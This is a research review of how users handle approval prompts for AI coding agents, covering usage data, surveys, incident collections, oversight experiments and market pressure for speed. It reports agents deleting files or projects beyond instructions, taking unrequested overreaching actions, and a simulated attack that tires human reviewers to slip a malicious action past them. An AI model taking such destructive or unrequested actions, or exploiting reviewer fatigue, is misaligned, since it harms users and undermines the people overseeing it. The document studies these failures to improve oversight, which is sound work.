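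A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because most requests are probably harmless and an attentive user should approve those. Suppose 5 of 10,000 prompts concern harmful actions. One user reads every prompt and refuses all five, along with 295 harmless actions that seem a clumsy way to do the job. Another refuses 300 harmless actions and approves all five harmful ones. Both users approve 97% of the prompts. A third user who refused only the harmful actions would approve 99.95%, and might look like the least attentive of the three.

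Telling these users apart requires knowing which actions were harmful and how many of those the users refused. Ordinary usage records seldom contain this information. Anthropic collected it in a test with 1,053 paid testers, but the setting was artificial.

Plans also differ from prompts in ways that have little to do with attention. A user may reject a plan just to ask for changes, since it covers the whole job and leaves room for personal preference, while a prompt about a single command often leaves nothing to discuss. Wang and colleagues observe that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line, whereas plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer much more information. The 39% figure still shows that users will say no when a stop gives them something they can judge.

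Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. If Anthropic measured both rates the same way, refusals have fallen by more than half. This could mean that users are less attentive, the agent makes fewer bad proposals, or newer users differ from earlier ones.

Records of users removing prompts are easier to interpret, because removing a prompt takes a deliberate step. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. Bypass mode was on from the start in 25% of interactive sessions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

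Many of these rules allow more than their wording suggests. Anthropic found that 5% of them allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so the company considers an interpreter rule practically equivalent to allowing everything. Someone who writes one to avoid prompts during routine tests may not realise this. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of "always allow" buttons, which reduce fatigue but widen the agent's permissions without drawing attention to the change.

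These numbers overstate how many people work without any protection. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once. The 25% is a share of sessions, and heavy users contribute more of them, so fewer than 25% of users may habitually start in bypass mode. Some of those users presumably run the agent in a sandbox, where it can reach only certain files, and may lose little by skipping the prompts. The 25% is also hard to compare with the auto-approve rates from February, because a session that starts with prompts can continue without them.

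Users may also loosen oversight when they load a shared skill, a package of instructions that someone else wrote for a particular task. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) found that about one in seventeen of 1.53 million shared skills contains an instruction that loosens oversight.

### Accidents with and without prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents misusing files. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for running an agent with all approvals switched off. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where programmers report faults in software, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. In 158 reports, an agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described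 a weakness without demonstrated damage.

The researchers then classified the causes, and a case could have more than one. The model contributed to 168 cases, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to rename. The harness contributed to 218 cases, usually because its safeguards had gaps or its rules were too rigid. User review was a factor in 105 cases. Of these, 80 involved auto-approve, and 31 involved prompts that didn't give users enough information to decide.

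Auto-approve's share of the reports, 80 of 290 (28%), doesn't establish that it is dangerous. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode, so auto-approve would appear in roughly that share of reports if accidents were equally likely in every session. The two figures come from different products and periods, so their similarity doesn't show that auto-approve is safe. Public reports also don't include how many sessions of each kind went well, and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a lost paragraph.

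Individual cases show more about how prompts fail. One Cursor user switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A user who removes a safeguard for one task has to remember to restore it, and users who find the prompts annoying have less reason to do so.

Too many confirmations can also undermine a protection that works without the user's attention. Some products run commands in a sandbox and, if a command fails there, ask whether to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests like this pushed users to disable the sandbox entirely.

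Close reading would not have prevented every accident either. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that uses several commands in a dense block of code to replace a single word in a file. Users who took more time or care would catch few harmful actions from prompts like these unless the software also told them which files would change.

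At least some data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where the reports made clear whether it could be recovered. Another 31% were easy to repair, and 29% took substantial effort. A grace period could have helped many of the owners who permanently lost data, whether or not they had read a prompt. It would not help with a leaked password, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

Anthropic's August post comes closer to comparing accident rates. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data for this purpose. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in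 auto mode.

These users chose their own modes, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic also doesn't say what share of all sessions in each mode its systems flagged, so the percentages aren't accident rates for ordinary use. The comparison leaves out bypass mode, which would show what happens when nothing replaces the prompts. It does show that serious damage users hadn't requested occurred in sessions where they had kept approval prompts.

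### Why users stop reading

The survey by Wu and colleagues doesn't fit well with the idea that users approve prompts out of carelessness. It asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% (64 people) among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

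Developers can inspect finished code at their own pace, with the changes marked. To answer an approval prompt, they have to predict an action's effect in the middle of the job, and some effects never appear in the code. Respondents who regularly inspected marked changes were more careful with four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes marked gives people something concrete to check.

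If users weighed the effort of reviewing each prompt against the benefit, they would give most of their attention to the riskiest requests, and there is some sign that they do. The share who often approved without close review was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%. But 21% is still a lot for requests that can expose passwords. How much freedom developers gave their agents also depended much more on the developer (28% of the variation) than on the kind of work (2%). Many products set permissions for a whole session, so a person's general habit may determine permissions that ought to depend on the task.

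Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These results make it doubtful that publishing accident rates alone would get people to read prompts.

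Approving without close review can be sensible when an action is familiar or low-risk, and Wu and colleagues describe it as a habit respondents reported, without calling it a mistake. The survey had no question about which actions developers had already allowed through standing rules. Because it collected all responses at one time, it can't show whether respondents heard about accidents before or after forming their habits.

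Salerno and colleagues give a fuller account of motives. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the results to design a survey that 115 people completed. The 107 who went on to the permission questions could choose more than one answer.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Approve by default | 21% |
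| Refuse blanket permission and want to be asked each time | 22% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |

Fatigue comes up throughout the interviews. One participant found reading and answering each request exhausting. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. The survey found a similar problem with the agent's explanations of its reasoning, which 42% said they sometimes skipped or stopped reading early because of time, fatigue or too much information.

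Under time pressure, even people who know what they should check sometimes skip it. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described having the agent generate it, then testing and shipping it without reading any of it. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who did so more readily also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, although the link was weak. Competition among colleagues can therefore make approval prompts less effective, even if the developer leaves them in place.

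Context can raise or lower users' attention to approval prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. About 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Several interviewees relaxed when the agent was confined to a sandbox. The idea that people ration their attention according to risk fits these answers better than it fits Wu and colleagues' answers on approval habits, perhaps because a sensible rule is easier to state than to follow during a long session.

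Respondents' answers about their own attention also vary with the question. In one answer, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, but elsewhere in the survey 70% of the same group said they paid close attention to permissions. In the much smaller sample of *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. None of these studies involved observing people at work, and respondents have some reason to present themselves as careful.

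Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. Someone who clicks "allow" fifty times may trust the agent, but may also be tired or running late. A product that learned from those clicks to stop asking could turn a tired or hurried choice into a permanent setting. The same caution applies to the 97% approval rate and the growing number of standing rules, since users might have chosen differently if they had better options.

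### What would earn an agent more freedom

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to grant an agent more autonomy, and analysed 175 written answers. Of these, 66% mentioned more reliable work, 35% seeing what the agent was doing and why, 34% firm limits on what it could reach, and 19% ways to undo or contain its mistakes. Some answers mentioned more than one of these, and 59% mentioned at least one of the last three.

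As agents become more reliable, users see even less reason to keep approval prompts, including those for the rare action that would still do great damage. By contrast, firm limits and the ability to undo mistakes protect users without requiring a decision at every step. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled environment, and 81% were more willing when its scope was clearly limited.

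Users still want some confirmations. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of 16 participants would use automated review only for low-stakes tasks. Many people who switch off constant prompts could therefore welcome a few well-placed ones.

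Neither of the two larger surveys reports what developers think of a timed wait. A one-minute hold might appeal to the 19% who want to undo mistakes, or annoy the people who complained about clicking every ten seconds.

All these surveys relied on volunteers. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicate, too fast or otherwise suspect. They included only current users of coding agents, so the survey can't show how many people gave up on agents because of the prompts or after an accident. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

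The usage records don't have this problem, but they mostly describe one company's product, from a period when its default favoured manual approval. A product with a different default might attract different users and lead them to form different habits. Nearly everyone in the records and surveys was also doing software work, where people can test the result and often restore an earlier version. Anthropic expects that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. Someone who lets an agent handle email or payments may be unable to test the result or undo it. They might value a confirmation more than a programmer does, or understand it less.

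## Experiments: what confirmations and pauses catch, and what they cost

Usage records rarely show how many approved actions were harmful, but in an experiment, researchers can plant a harmful action and count how many people refuse it. If very few do, users who turn off confirmation prompts lose little protection. Experiments can also show whether people do better with fewer prompts or more detailed ones, and how they react to a pause that requires no action from them.

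### How many harmful actions people catch

The largest such test appears in the August 2026 post that announced Claude Code's new default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

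Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. The decline probably reflects fatigue, but it may also partly reflect differences between testers, since people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner and may have been paying less attention from the start.

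Tiredness can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. In the earlier example of a $1,000 loss and a prompt that takes $0.50 of the user's time, a prompt with a 17% catch rate pays for itself if at least one action in 340 is harmful. At a 5% catch rate, the break-even point is one in 100, and few users would run an agent that attempted something that harmful so often.

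The testers also added little to automated review. They caught six commands that it would have let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for automated review alone. For commands as obviously dangerous as these, a user who replaced prompts with automated review would have lost almost no protection, while one who removed prompts without replacing them would have lost a 13.6% chance of catching the command.

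The exact figure is open to doubt. Anthropic published it to support a product change it wanted to make. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and a programmer guarding an employer's live database would presumably read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and harmful commands in real work are often harder to recognise. Prompts were also frequent, so the test doesn't show how someone would treat a prompt that appears once a day. I would be surprised if better conditions raised the rate from 13.6% to 90%, but a rate two or three times as high seems quite possible.

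People did much better in an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026). *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In one case, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices. The file name and the recipient both looked fine.

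| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

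Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gap between the last two designs was small enough to be due to chance. Both were much more tiring, with workload scores of 43 and 44, compared with 27 for the short prompt.

Even with the short prompt, the volunteers caught 45% of forbidden actions, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. But they had nothing to do except judge requests, and half of the requests were bad. A programmer who meets one harmful action in 2,000 has much less reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues therefore came closer to measuring what people can catch when they are looking for trouble.

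### Whether fewer prompts protect people better

If each prompt uses up some attention, an agent that asks about everything could be less safe than one that asks about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a model. A checker gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer judges the first C requests perfectly. With each further request, reliability falls by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. After ℓ requests, reliability is

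r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore down to 20% by the 65th request. Raising the threshold lets more of the dangerous actions skip review, while lowering it tires the reviewer with harmless ones. Turan ran the model on 125 sample actions, most of them hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
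|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In another simulation, an attacker tries to tire the reviewer with harmless actions before slipping in a malicious one. If the checker sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions are enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. If it sends 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

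All of these results are simulated. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from that assumption. Turan also labelled the 125 actions alone. Three simulated reviewers (language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict person) agreed only moderately about which of the same actions were risky. Real reviewers also don't start out perfect. The decline in Anthropic's test, from 17% to 5%, is in the direction the model assumes but starts far below perfect.

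Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested fewer confirmation prompts with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and paperwork. The tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

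Some participants answered a prompt for every action. For others, a model let eight actions through and prompted them about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The rest first set their own rules for whether the agent could go ahead, needed permission, or was forbidden to act when spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Prompt for every action | Prompts for ten actions | Own rules |
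|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on oversight | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who saw ten prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for those who saw 18. They didn't block more overreach, but a session of 18 prompts may be too short to cause the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50. The six-point gap in blocking between the two groups may well be due to chance, so removing eight harmless prompts saved some time with little or no loss of protection.

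Participants who set their own rules did worst, but careless rules weren't the main reason. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were prompted for every action. Some had told Yan before the session that the agent should never take certain actions, yet they approved 24 of the 56 such actions that came up as prompts. The experiment doesn't show why, but perhaps people who had set the rules themselves felt they had already made the important decision.

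Participants reported high control under all three schemes, although one blocked a third less overreach than another. If people can't feel the difference, they are unlikely to choose a permission scheme for the protection it gives.

None of the actions had real consequences, and overreach isn't always harmful. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Yan also assigned the last participants only to the group with its own rules, but the result was similar without those participants.

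### Where a stop saves time

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases in which confirmations speed up the work, although the usual complaint is that they slow it down. Many of the consumer agents it examined ran a job to the end before showing the result. If an agent made an early mistake, the user had to find it and have everything after it redone.

The researchers built a model that places stops to minimise the expected time for the whole job. It uses the agent's accuracy at each step and the time needed to check the work, find a mistake and redo the steps after it. They then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task both with the model's stops and with a single check at the end.

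Stops cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% shorter, because people had fewer steps to review at once. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the version with stops and seven preferred the single check. 77% disagreed that the stops disrupted their work.

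Most people chose the version that interrupted them more, which is encouraging for anyone who wants confirmations to last. But the agent was very unreliable. Six of every seven trials contained a mistake, and the accuracy rates in the model imply that only about a third of jobs would finish without one.

A rough calculation shows how much the time saved by a check depends on the agent's accuracy. The shopping task had eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so the chance of a mistake in the first four steps was 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41%. If there has been a mistake, stopping halfway avoids 80 seconds of further work based on it. That saves 33 seconds on average, before subtracting the time the check takes. If the agent got 99% of steps right, the chance of a mistake would fall to 4% and the average saving to about three seconds, less than most checks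 would take. As agents improve, stops that people now welcome for saving time will start to slow them down.

The calculation assumes that the agent can redo any mistake, but a permanent deletion cannot be undone. For such actions, Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work study mandatory stops, however accurate the agent is. The stops in their study would not prevent a deletion, because the user reviews steps that the agent has already taken. They also tested these stops only against a check at the end, so it is unclear how much people would like them compared with a prompt before every action.

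### How people react to waiting

People might tolerate an enforced delay better than a confirmation prompt, but most experiments on waiting involve chatbots rather than agents. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did short writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Each person had the same delay throughout.

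The delay had no detectable effect on what people did. They sent about as many requests with a 20-second wait as with a 2-second one, and copied answers about as often. But the delay did affect how they rated the answers, even though the same model wrote all of them. On a seven-point scale, the 2-second group rated the answers 5.8 for thoughtfulness, against 6.1 in the 9-second and 20-second groups. The 2-second group also rated the answers slightly less useful than the 9-second group did (6.2 against 6.4).

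Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive. Only five said they had used the time, for example to plan their next question. If people accept waits because they think the machine is working, the result may not carry over to a hold on an agent's action, since the agent has already decided what to do and an honest label would make that clear. Tan and colleagues warn that a delay made to look like thought can be deceptive.

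Their participants also experienced only one speed. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked to animated characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds, so they could compare the delays. Of these people, 31 liked a character with the shortest delay best. Someone who can switch a delay off can make the same comparison, so this result may better predict what users would do. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) also reports that long waits made people less likely to keep asking questions, and that extra waiting did not detectably improve their votes on the answers.

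*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) used a wait to make people think, rather than to protect them. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to make their own choice first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

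When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for designs that forced them to engage. These are averages over several designs, so they don't show what the 30-second wait achieved alone. On the same questions, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 27% with the forcing designs and 8% with immediate advice, so the extra effort didn't make up for the bad advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

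In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short texts with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One hid its answer and revealed it for only 15 seconds at a time. All six chatbots increased workload and time spent, although participants also felt that the text was more their own. Chen and Gero considered making people wait a long time for an answer, but dropped the idea as out of proportion to a short exchange and likely to feel like a punishment. They also had to disable copying in the timed version, because people could have escaped the timer by pasting the answer elsewhere. Users of a real product would look for similar ways around a delay.

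No published experiment seems to have given people an agent with an enforced delay and let them switch it off. Yan suggests giving users a short countdown in which to cancel reversible actions, but didn't test one. A useful test would randomly assign people to a countdown, a prompt or neither, let them change the setting, and follow them for some weeks. It would also need a planted harmful action, to show whether anyone watches the countdown. Chatbot studies are a poor substitute because people usually wait for a chatbot's answer, but may be doing something else during an agent's countdown.

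### Which stops users have reason to keep

Users can catch more harmful actions when an agent asks for fewer confirmations. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, four of them harmful and evenly spread. At Anthropic's rates, the user catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about every action, the user catches 0.32 harmful actions on average (0.17 for the first and 0.05 for each of the other three).

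Now suppose it asks only about the 40 most suspicious actions, and these include three of the four harmful ones. The user answers a fifth as many prompts and catches 0.51. If the 40 include only two harmful actions, the user catches 0.34, about the same as when asked about everything. If they include only one, the user catches 0.17, which is worse. The case for fewer prompts therefore depends on how well the developer chooses them.

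Fewer prompts also leave time for better ones. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, 200 short prompts take 54 minutes, while 40 prompts that show the user's restriction and the combined effect take 22. Using the saved time for better prompts seems more promising, because asking less often is unlikely to be enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts did not refuse more overreach, and even the fresh testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands.

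A confirmation is most likely to survive if it appears rarely, tells the user what will happen, and comes either before an action that nobody can undo or at an early point where a mistake would spoil the rest of the job. Such a confirmation takes little of the user's time and has a fair chance of catching a problem. The closest evidence on whether users would leave it on is the rules Yan's participants wrote to govern when an agent could spend, send, delete or read private information. Only 10 of the 140 rules let the agent act without asking, while 114 required a confirmation. However, participants wrote the rules before answering any prompts and lived with them for only one simulated day.

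## Evidence on whether faster agents win customers

The payoff table in the theory section is based on the assumption that if only one of two rival developers drops its slowdown, it takes customers from the other. If few customers would move, developers could keep their prompts without losing much business. The evidence on this is indirect and comes from a simulated market, price lists, one developer's productivity figure and a laboratory game. None of it measures how many customers an agent loses by making them wait.

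### When AI models do the buying

The most striking result in favour of speed comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulated trade between AI agents shopping for customers and AI agents selling for businesses. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

A customer's agent starts with a request, such as crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, writes to some of the businesses it finds, receives offers with items and prices, and pays for one. The order is worth twice the average price of the items if it includes everything the customer wanted, and nothing otherwise. The customer's gain is that value minus the price paid. If the items cost $20 on average, an $18 order leaves the customer $22 better off when it meets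 the whole request, but $18 worse off if the restaurant has no live music.

Bansal and colleagues then compared how often the buying agents accepted the first, second and third offers they received. Microsoft's summary page for the project, *Magentic Marketplace*, lists these shares by model.

| Model acting as buyer | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
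| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Another model, Qwen3-14B, rarely completed a payment. GPT-4.1 was the most likely to look beyond the first offer. When it hired contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

The advantage came from answering first, since being listed first made little difference to the stronger models. Bansal and colleagues ran a separate test with three identical businesses, varying only the order of the search results, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each business about equally often.

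Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, which they describe as an advantage of speed over quality. The exact multiple is uncertain. All the shares in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 purchases. If so, the 13-fold advantage measured with Gemini means that it chose the first offer 13 times and the third offer once, and a single different choice could have cut the advantage to sixfold. The shares also don't show how much better a late offer would have to be to win.

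Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring lost quality. When the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers did worse with every model tested. With Claude Sonnet 4, customers' combined gain fell from about 1,800 to 600. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents wrote to more unsuitable businesses, received poor offers early and accepted them.

In a market like this, a restaurant whose agent waited for the owner to approve each offer would lose most of its sales to restaurants whose agents replied at once. Requiring confirmation could therefore greatly reduce sales for agents that sell to other agents. But a person choosing a coding agent can try several instead of taking the first one that answers, and may use the chosen one for months. All the models were also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less likely to take the first offer. The market's operator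 could also remove the advantage of replying first by collecting offers for a minute and showing them together, much as some financial exchanges limit the advantage of speed.

### What customers pay for faster output

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell faster service from the same model, so their prices give some idea of what speed is worth to customers. Both companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, with separate rates for the text the model reads (input) and the text it writes (output).

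Anthropic says its fast mode runs the same Claude Opus model up to 2.5 times faster with identical quality. When the company launched it for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it cost up to six times the standard rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, it cost twice the standard rate (*Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*). Vercel, which resells access to AI models, lists the fast version of the later Opus 5 at the same price as that of Opus 4.8, $10 for input and $50 for output.

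OpenAI renamed its priority processing "Fast mode" in July 2026. *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises speeds up to 2.5 times faster for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists current prices for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, along with a more expensive service called Ultrafast.

| Service | Standard price per million tokens (input / output) | Price for faster output | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
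| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode at launch | $5 / $25 | $30 / $150 | 500% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Fast | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast until the end of February 2027 | $8 / $40 | $24 / $120 | 200% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast from March 2027 | $8 / $40 | $48 / $240 | 500% |

Suppose a job on Opus 4.8 reads a million tokens, writes 100,000 and takes 50 minutes at standard speed. It costs $7.50 at the standard rate and $15 in fast mode. If the model really runs 2.5 times faster and spends no time waiting for other software, the job takes 20 minutes. The customer pays an extra $7.50 to save half an hour, or $0.25 a minute. At the launch price for Opus 4.6, saving the same half hour would have cost $37.50, or $1.25 a minute. Someone who values their time at $0.50 a minute, as in the earlier examples, would buy fast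 mode at the lower price but not at the higher one.

Some customers presumably pay for fast mode, or developers would have little reason to keep offering it. A price list doesn't show how many, and the premium reflects more than demand, since part of it covers the extra computing that Vercel says fast mode uses for each request. A developer can also speed up an agent by removing an approval prompt, which takes no extra computing. Customers who buy fast mode stay with the same developer, so their purchases don't show that anyone would switch to a rival for speed.

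More importantly, these are prices for faster output, not for removing a safety pause. A faster model reaches its next approval prompt sooner, but the user takes just as long to answer it. If the user in the example spends ten minutes of the job answering prompts, that is a sixth of the hour at standard speed and a third of the half hour in fast mode. Customers who pay for speed may therefore be especially keen to turn prompts off. It would be useful to know whether they do.

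Developers also charge less for slower service. OpenAI takes 30% off the price of GPT-6.2 Astra for background requests with a two-hour completion window, and 40% off for an eight-hour window, which lowers the price of output from $40 to $24 per million tokens. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recommends standard speed for long unattended runs and fast mode for live work such as debugging. Speed seems to matter most when a person is waiting, so pausing an overnight job for a few minutes might drive away very few customers.

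The discount's window applies to each request, so an agent that needed 20 requests in sequence could take up to 40 hours with a two-hour window. The offer is therefore better suited to separate pieces of work, such as summarising a thousand documents, and doesn't show that customers would accept long waits throughout an agent's work.

### The 25% figure

In an August 2026 post on auto mode, Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted it, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in a shared program. Anthropic attributes the increase to tasks that run longer without interruption. Managers would probably find this figure more persuasive than a speed measurement.

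These users had chosen auto mode, and programmers who produce a lot have the most reason to get rid of prompts. Suppose heavy users submit 12 pull requests a month and everyone else submits six, whatever mode they use. If two-thirds of auto mode users are heavy users, compared with one-third of the others, auto mode users will average 10 pull requests and the others eight, a difference of 25% even though auto mode has no effect.

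The true effect could still be positive. An agent that doesn't stop for answers can keep working while its user is away, and one person can run several at once. But pull requests vary in size and quality, and a programmer who submits more of them may be splitting up the same work or leaving more for colleagues to check. Switching randomly chosen teams to auto mode and counting the changes still in use months later would give a better estimate.

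A 25% gain, even if real, wouldn't show that removing a safeguard wins customers. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with automated review, so the comparison is between two ways of checking an agent. The figure also measures how much existing customers produce, rather than how many new customers signed up. Even if the figure is wrong, it may influence what companies buy, because a company that believed it would have a strong reason to prefer an agent with few prompts.

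### How people act when speed wins the prize

A laboratory race can show how people behave when they believe speed wins. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe to move forward one step or Unsafe to move forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player ahead at the end won 100 points (worth £2), and tied players split the prize.

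Players also earned points each round. If both played Safe, they earned 1 each, and if both played Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

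Under these rules, a player gains by being slightly less careful than the other. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk of a setback, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player has a 10% risk of a setback but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an expected 99 points, and the other gets about 9. A player who chooses Unsafe in every round against a Safe player can expect only 12 points. A developer that removes one minor prompt but keeps the important ones is in a similar position to the player who chooses Unsafe once, if customers notice the difference in speed.

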